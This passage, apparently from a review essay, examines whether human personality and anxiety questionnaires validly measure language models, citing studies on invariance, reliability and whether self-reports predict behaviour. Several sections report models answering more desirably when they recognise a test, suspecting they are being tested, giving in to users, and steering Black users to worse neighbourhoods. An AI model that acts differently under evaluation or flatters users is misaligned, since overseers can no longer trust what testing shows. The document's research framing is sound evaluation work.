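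Standardised loadings also depend on how much the respondents differ, which weakens this comparison. If the 100 runs differed in openness only about a third as much as people do, the loading would fall from 0.60 to 0.25 even if the item worked identically in both groups. Runs of a single model may well differ that little. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave them out.

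### Two comparisons of structure

An earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), avoided part of this problem by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B play different characters. It used 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing, and tested the models with the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory.

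In people, an exploratory analysis of the BFI-2 gives five clear blocks, each containing the items for one trait. None of the models produced these blocks under any of the prompts. GPT-4 separated some forward-keyed items from reverse-keyed ones, but the other two models hardly did.

The researchers also ran confirmatory factor analyses, in which the analyst specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and then checks how well the correlations fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and close to 0 if the specified factors explain no more than assuming that all items are unrelated. Values of at least 0.95 count as acceptable. With each item in a fresh context, the results were:

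| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-factors per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The human value in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 had a slightly higher alpha than people, but its answers fitted the intended structure less well, so an engineer who checked only reliability would have missed the problem.

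But the human answers don't reach 0.95 either. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's fit is close to that of people. The clearest difference appears when each trait is split into three sub-factors, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. The human fit then improves, while GPT-4's gets much worse. Extra factors should normally allow a better fit, so GPT-4's drop may partly reflect how the researchers set up the analysis. A hundred respondents are also few for 60 items, which tends to lower the CFI. The missing blocks are therefore better evidence against invariance than the fit values.

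Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They varied the temperature between runs instead of assigning personas. The two questionnaires were the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, including honesty-humility, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 items on psychopathy, entitlement and cruelty.

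On the HEXACO-60, the human answers fitted the expected structure only moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75. The same analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. Exploratory analysis gave mostly sensible factors for the human answers, but for both of these models the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little for any analysis. On the dark scale, none of the models' answers were suitable for factor analysis.

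Peereboom and colleagues also show how average scores alone could mislead a researcher. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting its way. But its scores on dark traits rose with its honesty-humility scores, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas in people the correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were about −0.2, in the same direction as people's, so a researcher who relied on them might have accepted the questionnaires as valid for GPT-4 despite its incoherent factors.

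### What happens to the score

When the factors differ, the same total can mean different things. Suppose that half of an extraversion questionnaire is about talking a lot and the other half is about having a busy social life. In people the two tend to go together, so a mean of 3 usually indicates someone moderately extraverted. In chatbots they may be unrelated:

| Chatbot | Items about talking | Items about social life | Total mean |
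|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Chatbot A talks constantly and truthfully says it has no friends, while Chatbot C gives short replies and claims to have many. If the shop wants a chatbot that keeps its replies short, the questionnaire's total score won't help it choose, but the score on the first half might. A change in the total after further training would be just as hard to interpret.

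Human-like average scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in models as in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that average human scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that always picks the same option, regardless of the items' content, gets close to 3 on a balanced questionnaire and so can look like an average person.

### Newer models and the human standard

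The models in both studies are now several generations old. Serapio-García and colleagues got closer to the human structure with GPT-4o, and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested newer models as "digital twins", which receive information about a real person and answer as that person would. Gemma 4 31B grouped the Big Five items as people do under a wide range of conditions. Qwen 3.5 Plus often did so only after the researchers removed several items, and in one case it still did not. Grouping the items as people do shows configural invariance, the weakest form of measurement invariance, which does not justify comparing a twin's score with a person's. The twins were also imitating particular people, so the results may not apply to a shop's chatbot answering as itself.

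*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) found equal loadings for simulated men and women, but less support for equal intercepts. Because both groups were simulated, the items could work the same way in each and still work differently in real people.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that human populations often fail tests of invariance too, and that a model can hardly be expected to resemble people more closely than groups of people resemble one another. This is a good reason not to treat one missed threshold as proof that a model has no personality. But when two human groups fail the test, psychologists have reason not to compare their average scores, and the same caution should apply to models. Peereboom and colleagues also found failures much more basic than a narrowly missed threshold, while the same items gave mostly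 sensible results for the people in their study.

### Who is the respondent?

With people, it is clear who filled in the questionnaire. With a language model, the respondent could be the trained network, the assistant that users meet by default, a persona, or the assistant as it is in one conversation. Each choice leads to a different sample and a different kind of individual difference:

| Respondent | A sample consists of | Scores differ because of |
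|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Different models, each tested under many prompts | Training |
| Default assistant | Different products with their standard settings | Training and the company's instructions |
| Persona | Many descriptions given to one model | The descriptions |
| One conversation | Many conversations with one assistant | Earlier turns and random choice of tokens |

Peereboom and colleagues treated each run of a model as a separate respondent, which affects how to interpret their results. If GPT-4 has one fixed personality, its runs differ only by chance, and factor analysis should find no meaningful traits. If one person filled in the same questionnaire 400 times in quick succession, the answers probably wouldn't yield six clear traits either. The study therefore shows that runs of GPT-4 don't differ from one another as people do, but it can't rule out that GPT-4 as a whole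 differs from other models in honesty or agreeableness.

Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate a structure if each model were a single individual. They add that the dark traits and honesty-humility should still correlate negatively. That doesn't follow, because chance variation within one respondent need not resemble the differences between respondents.

Reliability also depends on the choice. Suppose agreeableness scores have a variance of 0.30 between personas, 0.04 between models, 0.05 between conversations and 0.01 between repetitions. An engineer who compares personas on one model, with one conversation each, gets a reliability of 0.30/0.36, or 0.83. If the engineer instead compares models without personas, again with one conversation each, reliability is 0.04/0.10, or 0.40. Averaging ten conversations per model raises it to about 0.87. A published reliability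 for personas is therefore little help in judging whether a shop can use the test to choose between suppliers.

Treating each model as one respondent makes the comparison with people more natural, but it is hard to say what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many descended from a few pretrained networks. Some were specialised for tasks such as writing code. As with Reuben and colleagues' 88 models, the effective sample may be much smaller than the number of models, and new models may make the sample outdated before anyone has validated a test on it.

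The shop's engineers could test several models under the shop's instructions, or one model under several versions of those instructions. These are different samples, and a test may work in only one of them.

### The same model in Chinese and English

The study of nine models treated each deployed model as a respondent and checked how its answers changed with language. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, respect for authority, dominance and extraversion, and lower on fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. The size of the changes varied a lot between models, and GPT-5.4 changed least.

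When a shop's chatbot scores differently in two languages, the difference could come from the model or from the translated items, as with the multilingual model that Pellert and colleagues tested. The shop can't tell from the scores alone whether it has, in effect, one chatbot or two. Psychologists face similar doubts when they compare countries, and they check for invariance before they interpret the averages.

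The profiles were still partly consistent across languages. A classifier trained on the English answers identified which of the nine models had produced a set of Chinese answers with up to 78% accuracy, and up to 73% in the other direction, compared with 11% for guessing. This is good evidence that the answers contain stable information about each model, but that could include habits such as preferring high numbers or leaving items unanswered. The researchers therefore call the profiles "signatures" and don't interpret them as human traits.

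The models also left 17.2% of items unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Across both languages, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8% unanswered, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left 1.9%. The researchers averaged whatever answers each model gave, so two models' extraversion scores may be based on different items. If a model skips every question about parties but answers those about talking, its score measures something narrower than the scores of models that answered everything.

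### The interviewer's manner

Changing the conversation before the test can matter even more than changing the language. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. One experiment had 100 sessions, 25 for each of four interviewing styles. Every session ended with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 to 14 indicates moderate anxiety, and 15 or more indicates severe anxiety.

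| Interviewer's style | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral, structured interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

In one session in the last group, the model declined to answer the items, so that group's mean covers 24 sessions. All four conditions used the same questions. A researcher who interviewed only warmly and one who interviewed only neutrally might both have got highly repeatable results, but the first would have found moderate anxiety in the models and the second would have found none.

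People's answers can also depend on who is asking, but a questionnaire would be of little use for measuring anxiety if this moved whole groups of people from almost 0 to 13. Consistency with the conversation is a simpler explanation for the models' scores. After several turns about shame and pressure with a sympathetic therapist, high ratings for nervousness are the most plausible continuation. The score may therefore reflect the character the conversation has produced.

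Khadangi and colleagues found that, despite these changes, the models in all four conditions kept returning to their training, their evaluation and the limits on what they may do. They used emotional language with a warm interviewer and technical language with a neutral one. In a separate experiment, starting a fresh conversation for each question hardly reduced the overall number of such themes. The researchers conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema". They use the term for a pattern in the output and make no claim about suffering.

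There is good evidence that the themes recur, but less support for interpreting them as a conflict. Training and evaluation are most of what a chatbot can truthfully mention when someone asks about its past or its relationship with the people who rely on it. The themes also appeared in a performance review, but that too involves questions about evaluation and limitations. A better test would use topics with no obvious link to the model's development. Even if the themes are stable, the GAD-7 does not measure them, since they were still present when the score was zero.

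Claude declined to play the client and said it had no feelings to report. Any ranking of the four companies' models by anxiety would therefore have to leave Claude out or count its refusal as calmness, and neither option would measure its anxiety.

### Respondents that recognise the test

A language model may have read a test's items many times, along with the scoring key and articles about what the scores mean, whereas most people who take the test have never studied it. On an ability test, this can raise the model's score because it remembers the answers. A personality questionnaire has no correct answers, but a model can learn which answers people usually give and which ones make a good impression.

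Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) by varying how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire they put into one prompt. GPT-4's mean scores were 3.25 for conscientiousness and 2.87 for neuroticism with one item per prompt, and 4.20 and 2.02 with 20 items. Its scores for extraversion, openness and agreeableness also rose. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

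Every model tested scored higher in the desirable direction when prompts contained ten items instead of one. The shift was 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Llama 2 and GPT-4 could therefore have the same score with single items and differ by 0.88 standard deviations with batches of ten. Such unequal shifts can change the models' ranking, whereas an equal shift would not.

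Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognizing the survey. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that single items came from a Big Five survey made its answers more desirable by about as much as presenting five items together, so the shift can't come only from having more text in the prompt. People's survey answers in the training text may have the same bias, and the model may simply reproduce it, so the result doesn't show that the model is trying to impress anyone.

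Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so memorised wording is not the main cause. The dark scale that Peereboom and colleagues used came out in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so neither model had seen the finished scale. Both models still gave incoherent answers, which means that familiarity with the items can't be the only reason human tests work badly on models.

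The newer results are mixed. Khadangi and colleagues gave models questionnaires either one item at a time or all at once. ChatGPT's extended-thinking mode scored 12 on the GAD-7 with single items and 0 with the whole questionnaire, which fits the explanation of Salecha and colleagues. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 with single items and 19 with the whole questionnaire, and it often continued to report symptoms after identifying the test. In the experiment on interviewing styles, the models could name the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, yet their average scores ranged from 0 to 14. Recognizing the test evidently doesn't determine the answers by itself, and which answers seem appropriate may depend on the role the model is playing.

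The two groups $g$ in the definition can be "tested" and "not tested". Invariance then requires a model with a given level of agreeableness to answer the same way whether or not it detects a test. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic reports that its recent models' outputs often include suspicion of being tested. Questionnaires are especially vulnerable to this problem because they look like tests, whereas engineers can try to make a simulated refund request look like an ordinary one.

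### Remedies for faking

Psychologists have long dealt with job applicants who want to look good, and researchers have tried several of their remedies on models. The simplest is to use reverse-keyed items. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. Shuffling the items, rewording them and changing the temperature made little difference. But a respondent who understands the reversed items can still see which answer looks better.

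Another remedy is to add a scale that detects people who exaggerate their virtues. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies this to models by asking them to mark statements about themselves as true or false. A well-known example is "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people can honestly claim this, so someone who agrees with many such statements is probably flattering themselves. But a chatbot may admit a mistake nearly every time a user points one out. Its agreement would then be accurate, and the detection scale itself would not measure the same thing in people and in models.

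Forced choice is more promising when the two statements are about equally flattering, such as "I finish my work on time" and "I listen to other people's problems". *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) cites substantial research in which this format reduced faking in people, and adapts it to models with a Big Five questionnaire that also records how strongly the respondent prefers one statement. However, choosing the first statement shows only that conscientiousness is stronger than agreeableness, and a model that is low on both still has to choose one. Matching the statements also depends on ratings of how desirable they are, and what looks good in a person may not be what a developer has trained a chatbot to prefer.

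One remedy, available only for models, is to present each item in an empty context, which leaves fewer clues that it belongs to a test. But an item such as "I worry about things" is still recognisable as part of a questionnaire, and the result may not represent how the model behaves in a long conversation. Salecha and colleagues recommend combining self-reports with behavioural data, which do not depend on the respondent's description of itself.

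### Using a score that means something else

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare using a human test on a language model to using a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse. Defenders of testing can reply that the number might still be useful. If it reliably rose before the motor failed, a mechanic would be right to watch it, as long as nobody took it for a heart rate.

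This reply is correct about prediction, because premises 1 and 3 don't require the score to mean what it means in people. Premise 2 could still hold too, since a questionnaire might measure some construct in models that has no human counterpart. But without invariance, the engineers can't rely on evidence from people. They can't conclude that a chatbot with a high agreeableness score will be cooperative because agreeable people are, or apply the GAD-7's cut-offs for moderate and severe anxiety to a model. They need to use data on models to show what the score is related to, and they should probably give it a different name.

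Researchers who want to use a test score to explain behaviour also need evidence about what causes the score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues favour a definition of validity under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They note that researchers can investigate this causal link more directly in models than in people, by changing the training data, the parameters or the context and checking whether the scores change as the theory predicts.

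Comparing models with one another requires invariance between models, even if nobody compares them with people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its average score considerably, but hardly anyone would say the model had become more intelligent in general. Personality scores have the same weakness. Suppose the shop's supplier releases a new version of the chatbot, trained to say it has no feelings. Its neuroticism score might fall from 3.5 to 1.5 even if it handled angry customers exactly as before.

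## Whether test scores predict what a model does

Premise 3 can hold even if the questionnaire measures something other than agreeableness, as long as chatbots with high scores approve more unjustified refunds. To test this, the shop's engineers need a criterion, which is an outside measure of behaviour, such as the share of unjustified requests each chatbot approves.

If questionnaire scores correlate with that share across chatbots, the questionnaire has criterion validity for refunds, though not necessarily for anything else. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret, because the scores may be unrelated to refunds or the engineers may have measured refunds too roughly to detect a relationship.

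### How a noisy criterion hides a connection

In classical test theory, both the test score and the criterion contain random error, so $X = T_X + E_X$ and $Y = T_Y + E_Y$. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance between $X$ and $Y$. They do add to the variances, which lowers the correlation:

$$r_{XY} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T_X, T_Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = \rho(T_X, T_Y)\,\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$$

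Here $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are the reliabilities of the test and the criterion. The correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$ except by chance. The correction for unreliability therefore divides the observed correlation by this ceiling.

Suppose chatbots approve 10% of unjustified refund requests on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between chatbots. If the engineers review 50 requests per chatbot, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4 points to each chatbot's measured refund rate. The measured rate then has a reliability of about 0.59, and even a perfect test would correlate with it at only 0.77. With 500 requests per chatbot, the reliability rises to 0.93 and the maximum correlation to 0.97.

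Juan Manuel Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares the models' self-reports of verbosity with people's ratings of how verbose the models' replies were. The correlation was 0.40. The people's ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so the ceiling on the correlation was $\sqrt{0.31}$, or about 0.56, if the self-reports are treated as free of error. Dividing 0.40 by that ceiling gives about 0.71, which looks like a strong relationship.

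But the correction adds no information. With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which includes zero and also values above 1, which are impossible for a correlation. Collecting more data would be a better remedy. About nine times as many ratings per model would raise the reliability from 0.31 to 0.80, and more models would narrow the interval.

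### How well traits predict behaviour in people

It would be unfair to expect a questionnaire to predict a model's behaviour better than it predicts a person's. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20, while their stated intentions about that behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. Traits therefore rarely account for more than about 4% of the variance in behaviour, compared with about 22% for intentions.

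Broad traits do badly here because a single act also depends on the situation. They can do much better when a researcher adds up many acts. If every refund decision correlates at 0.20 with agreeableness, and the decisions have nothing else in common, the total over $k$ decisions correlates with agreeableness at

$$r_k = \frac{0.20\,\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,0.20^2}}$$

For 50 decisions, that is 0.82. Real decisions of the same kind also share other influences, such as the shop's instructions, so the increase would be smaller. Still, a shop cares about its refund rate over thousands of requests, and a trait too weak to predict one decision might predict that rate well.

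### Coherent profiles and unpredictable choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues tested whether models' personality scores predict their behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

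The profiles looked sensible. Self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people, and scores varied less between runs than those of base models. The researchers then had the models do four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones cost points. More cards meant more risk.
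- In a word-association task, it paired names or terms for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", which gave a measure of stereotyping.
- In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice. This gave two measures, one of whether confidence matched accuracy and one of whether the two statements matched each other.
- In a test of sycophancy, it judged a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to agree counted as sycophancy.

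Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

Premise 3 doesn't require test scores to predict behaviour in the same direction as they do in humans. If agreeable models were reliably less sycophantic, for example, the engineers could still use that. The scores may also be somewhat related to behaviour, since 24% is well above the 5% expected by chance. But the associations changed across tasks and model families, so the engineers would have to measure their chatbot's behaviour to find out what its score means, which would leave little need for the score.

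The individual results also come from comparing runs of the same model under different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. A model with a very steady character would give researchers little variation to study. These results are therefore more useful for judging whether one model's behaviour shifts along with its self-reports than for deciding which of several models to buy.

Han and colleagues also deliberately created larger differences in the scores by telling the models to be agreeable. Agreeableness scores clearly distinguished the runs that had received the instruction, with standardised coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 depending on the wording. For sycophancy, the coefficients were only −0.05 to 0.32. Likewise, a persona with strong self-regulation changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking. So a lack of variation in the scores does not fully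 explain the weak associations.

### Tests of prejudice and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models with one another, which is closer to the shop's problem. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires and paired each one with a task that users might really set:

| Questionnaire | Task | Score for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
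| Sexism, 22 items | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How strongly the choice of words follows gender stereotypes |
| Racism, 8 items | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | How much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are |
| Moral values, 30 items | Give advice on 227 moral dilemmas | How often the advice follows a value such as fairness or respect for authority |

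Scores on the different questionnaires correlated much as they do in people. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. On their own, these correlations would be good convergent evidence.

The scores did not predict behaviour. Across 16 models (one didn't follow the task instructions well enough), all the correlations between questionnaire and task were negative or weakly positive, and those for sexism and racism were negative. A company that picked the model with the lowest racism score would therefore have tended to get one that sent Black users to worse-off neighbourhoods.

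Random noise in the tasks can't explain this. The reliability, estimated from how much each model's results varied over five runs, was about 0.83 for the letters and 0.99 for the housing advice, so the ceilings on the correlations were above 0.9. These figures account only for chance differences between runs, and a task with reliable results can still measure the wrong thing.

The score for the letters has such a problem. It counts "communal" words, which stereotypes associate with women, and the published list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", letters about women contain more listed words for purely grammatical reasons. A model that uses many pronouns may therefore look more sexist than one that repeats the candidate's name.

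The housing score has no such flaw, but model size may explain the negative correlation. Jung and colleagues noticed that larger models within a family tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire and treat users more unequally. The gap in neighbourhood quality rose from 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 for the largest. Steering users by race requires information about how neighbourhoods differ, which a small model may lack. Larger models may also be better at identifying the acceptable answers on a racism questionnaire. The negative correlation might therefore disappear among models of the same size.

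Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter doesn't. That would make questionnaires least useful for the attitudes that developers have trained models not to express.

### A questionnaire written for language models

All these tests used constructs that psychologists developed for people. Models may have stable traits that predict their behaviour but that these tests don't cover. Contreras tried to rule this out by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging, or agreeing with users too readily. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

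Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered 300 items 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Of these, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, about half of them reverse-keyed. For the other 60, the model read a description of a situation and chose one of four replies. Factor analysis of the statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept 100 items to measure them. The factors were nearly the same in both halves of the data but did not reproduce the Big Five. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor.

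To see how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. 151 people recruited from an online panel rated 300 of the replies on all five factors. The models' averages are based on a median of 37 ratings each. To estimate how reliable these averages are, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves, correlated the halves across models, and adjusted the result for the halves' smaller size.

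| Factor | What a high score stands for | Correlation of self-reports with people's ratings | Ceiling set by the ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures replies, engages | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.79 | −0.18 |
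| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The intervals for single factors are wide, and a moderate relationship remains possible for responsiveness, boldness and verbosity. But a questionnaire that predicted behavior well across the factors would have produced an average far above 0.18, even with ratings this noisy.

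The failure of self-reports to predict guardedness is the most informative one because people's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable. Raters could see that some models are more cautious than others, but the self-reports didn't reflect these differences. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was about two standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was close to average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

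Contreras also used measures that need no raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies and at 0.35 with how often it offered further help. The verbosity score may therefore reflect unrequested extras more than length.

These results make it hard to attribute the gap to the use of human constructs. The items describe things chatbots do, such as refusing requests and writing long answers, rather than human activities such as going to parties. Part of the objection still holds, because the five factors were derived from how models answered the items. The factors may therefore be dimensions of self-description, and models' behaviour might differ along other dimensions.

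The statements and the described situations were meant to cover the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Two kinds of self-report that disagree this much can't both predict the same behaviour well.

The criterion is also limited because it rests on 20 requests, most of which gave a model little occasion to show any particular trait. Contreras checked whether this mattered by using only the four requests written for each factor, and the average correlation was 0.01. But this check is weak because it leaves few ratings per model.

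### Why agreement with AI judges can mislead

Paying people to read chatbot replies is expensive, so developers often have other language models rate them. Contreras did the same, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. Each judge rated every reply except those from its own company's models.

Self-reports of responsiveness, a trait close to what people mean by a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have concluded that it works. Comparing several AI judges wouldn't have exposed the problem, because judges that share a bias agree with one another.

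The result is odd because the AI judges and the people agreed fairly well, at 0.59. Suppose self-reports, judges and people all reflected one common factor and were otherwise unrelated, with loadings $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1. Their correlations would be $ab$, $bc$ and $ac$, and then

$$ab \times bc = ab^2c \le ac$$

The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and AI judges share something that people's ratings lack. Similar training may have given many models the same idea of a good assistant, which affects both how they answer questionnaires and how they rate replies. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks left the agreement between self-reports and judges intact, so these features don't explain it.

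With 25 models, however, the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 could be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.04, but Contreras didn't correct for multiple tests, and the other four factors show no such pattern. The difference is a good reason to include human raters in any validation, but it doesn't yet prove a shared bias.

### Asking about one behaviour instead of a broad trait

Kocielnik, Han and several of their colleagues from *The Personality Illusion* later tried a different kind of questionnaire on the same problem. It is based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act on intentions, and that these depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they think they have. A Big Five item might be about whether the respondent is cautious, while the new items specify the act and the occasion, as in "When making risky decisions in this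 card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on the same four kinds of task as before. Each questionnaire covered two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The two policies, three temperatures, three seeds and three system prompts made 54 conditions per model, and the researchers correlated self-reports with behaviour across them. The models completed the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation in one version of the experiment, and in separate conversations with the same settings in the other.

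| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Agreement between the model's behaviour in the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking was 0.40, close to the 0.47 for people's intentions. The Big Five traits did not predict behavior on these three tasks. The best trait reached only 0.06 or 0.07, below even the weak human figure of 0.20. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task in a single model, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance.

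The comparison slightly favored the specific questionnaire. Its answers were likely to vary because a question about flipping cards carefully gets a different answer from one about going for gains, while a model's agreeableness has little reason to change with the temperature or the seed. The human figures of 0.20 and 0.47 come from comparing different people, whereas the figures in this experiment come from comparing conditions within one model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether broad traits could predict differences between models. The evidence from Jung and Contreras is more relevant to that question.

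### A common cause or the model's own earlier answers

Stated intentions can match behaviour for two reasons. Something stable in the model, such as the effects of its training, may shape both the answers and the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues call this a common cause. Or the questionnaire and the answers may affect the behaviour directly, because they are part of the text from which the model computes its next words. That is priming. In the same conversation, the probability of a behaviour $b$ is

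$$P(b \mid s, q, a, t;\; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $q$ the questionnaire, $a$ the model's answers, $t$ the task and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In a separate conversation it is only

$$P(b \mid s, t;\; \theta)$$

Any correlation that remains without $q$ and $a$ must come from the parameters, the system prompt and the other settings, which the two conversations still share.

Self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy when the questionnaire was not in the same conversation as the behaviour test. The self-reports were fairly consistent between the two versions (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour was not. After the questionnaire, models tended to act on the policy it described, although nobody had told them to. A shop that asked its chatbot about giving in to customers and then tested it in the same conversation would have measured the effect of its own questions.

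Honesty remained fairly predictable. In conditions where a model expressed a more favourable attitude to well-calibrated confidence, it also handled confidence better, even in a separate conversation. This is the study's best evidence for a common cause, but the shared system prompt could be part of that cause, just as the persona in the experiments by Serapio-García's team shaped both the questionnaire answers and the social-media posts. Kocielnik and colleagues regard the honesty result as provisional because the two policies for that task aren't true opposites, so they couldn't use one of their checks.

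For implicit bias, the correlation was stable but negative, so models that claimed to intend fairness produced more stereotyped associations. The researchers compare this with people who try to suppress a prejudice and fail. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. The policies come in opposite pairs, and the researchers adjusted the sign of the behaviour score to match each policy. If a model always endorsed fairness, rejected bias and made the same stereotyped associations, its stated intentions and adjusted behaviour scores would be strongly negatively correlated, although its behaviour never changed. The model's words would still contradict its behaviour, but a stronger claim of fairness wouldn't predict more bias.

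The correlations behind these averages also differed widely between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B, which had looked like one of the most consistent models, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Evidence that self-reports predict one model's behaviour is therefore no reason to trust another model's self-reports.

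Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 detailed personas to see whether a clearer identity would help. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but every model that had failed the test still failed it. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

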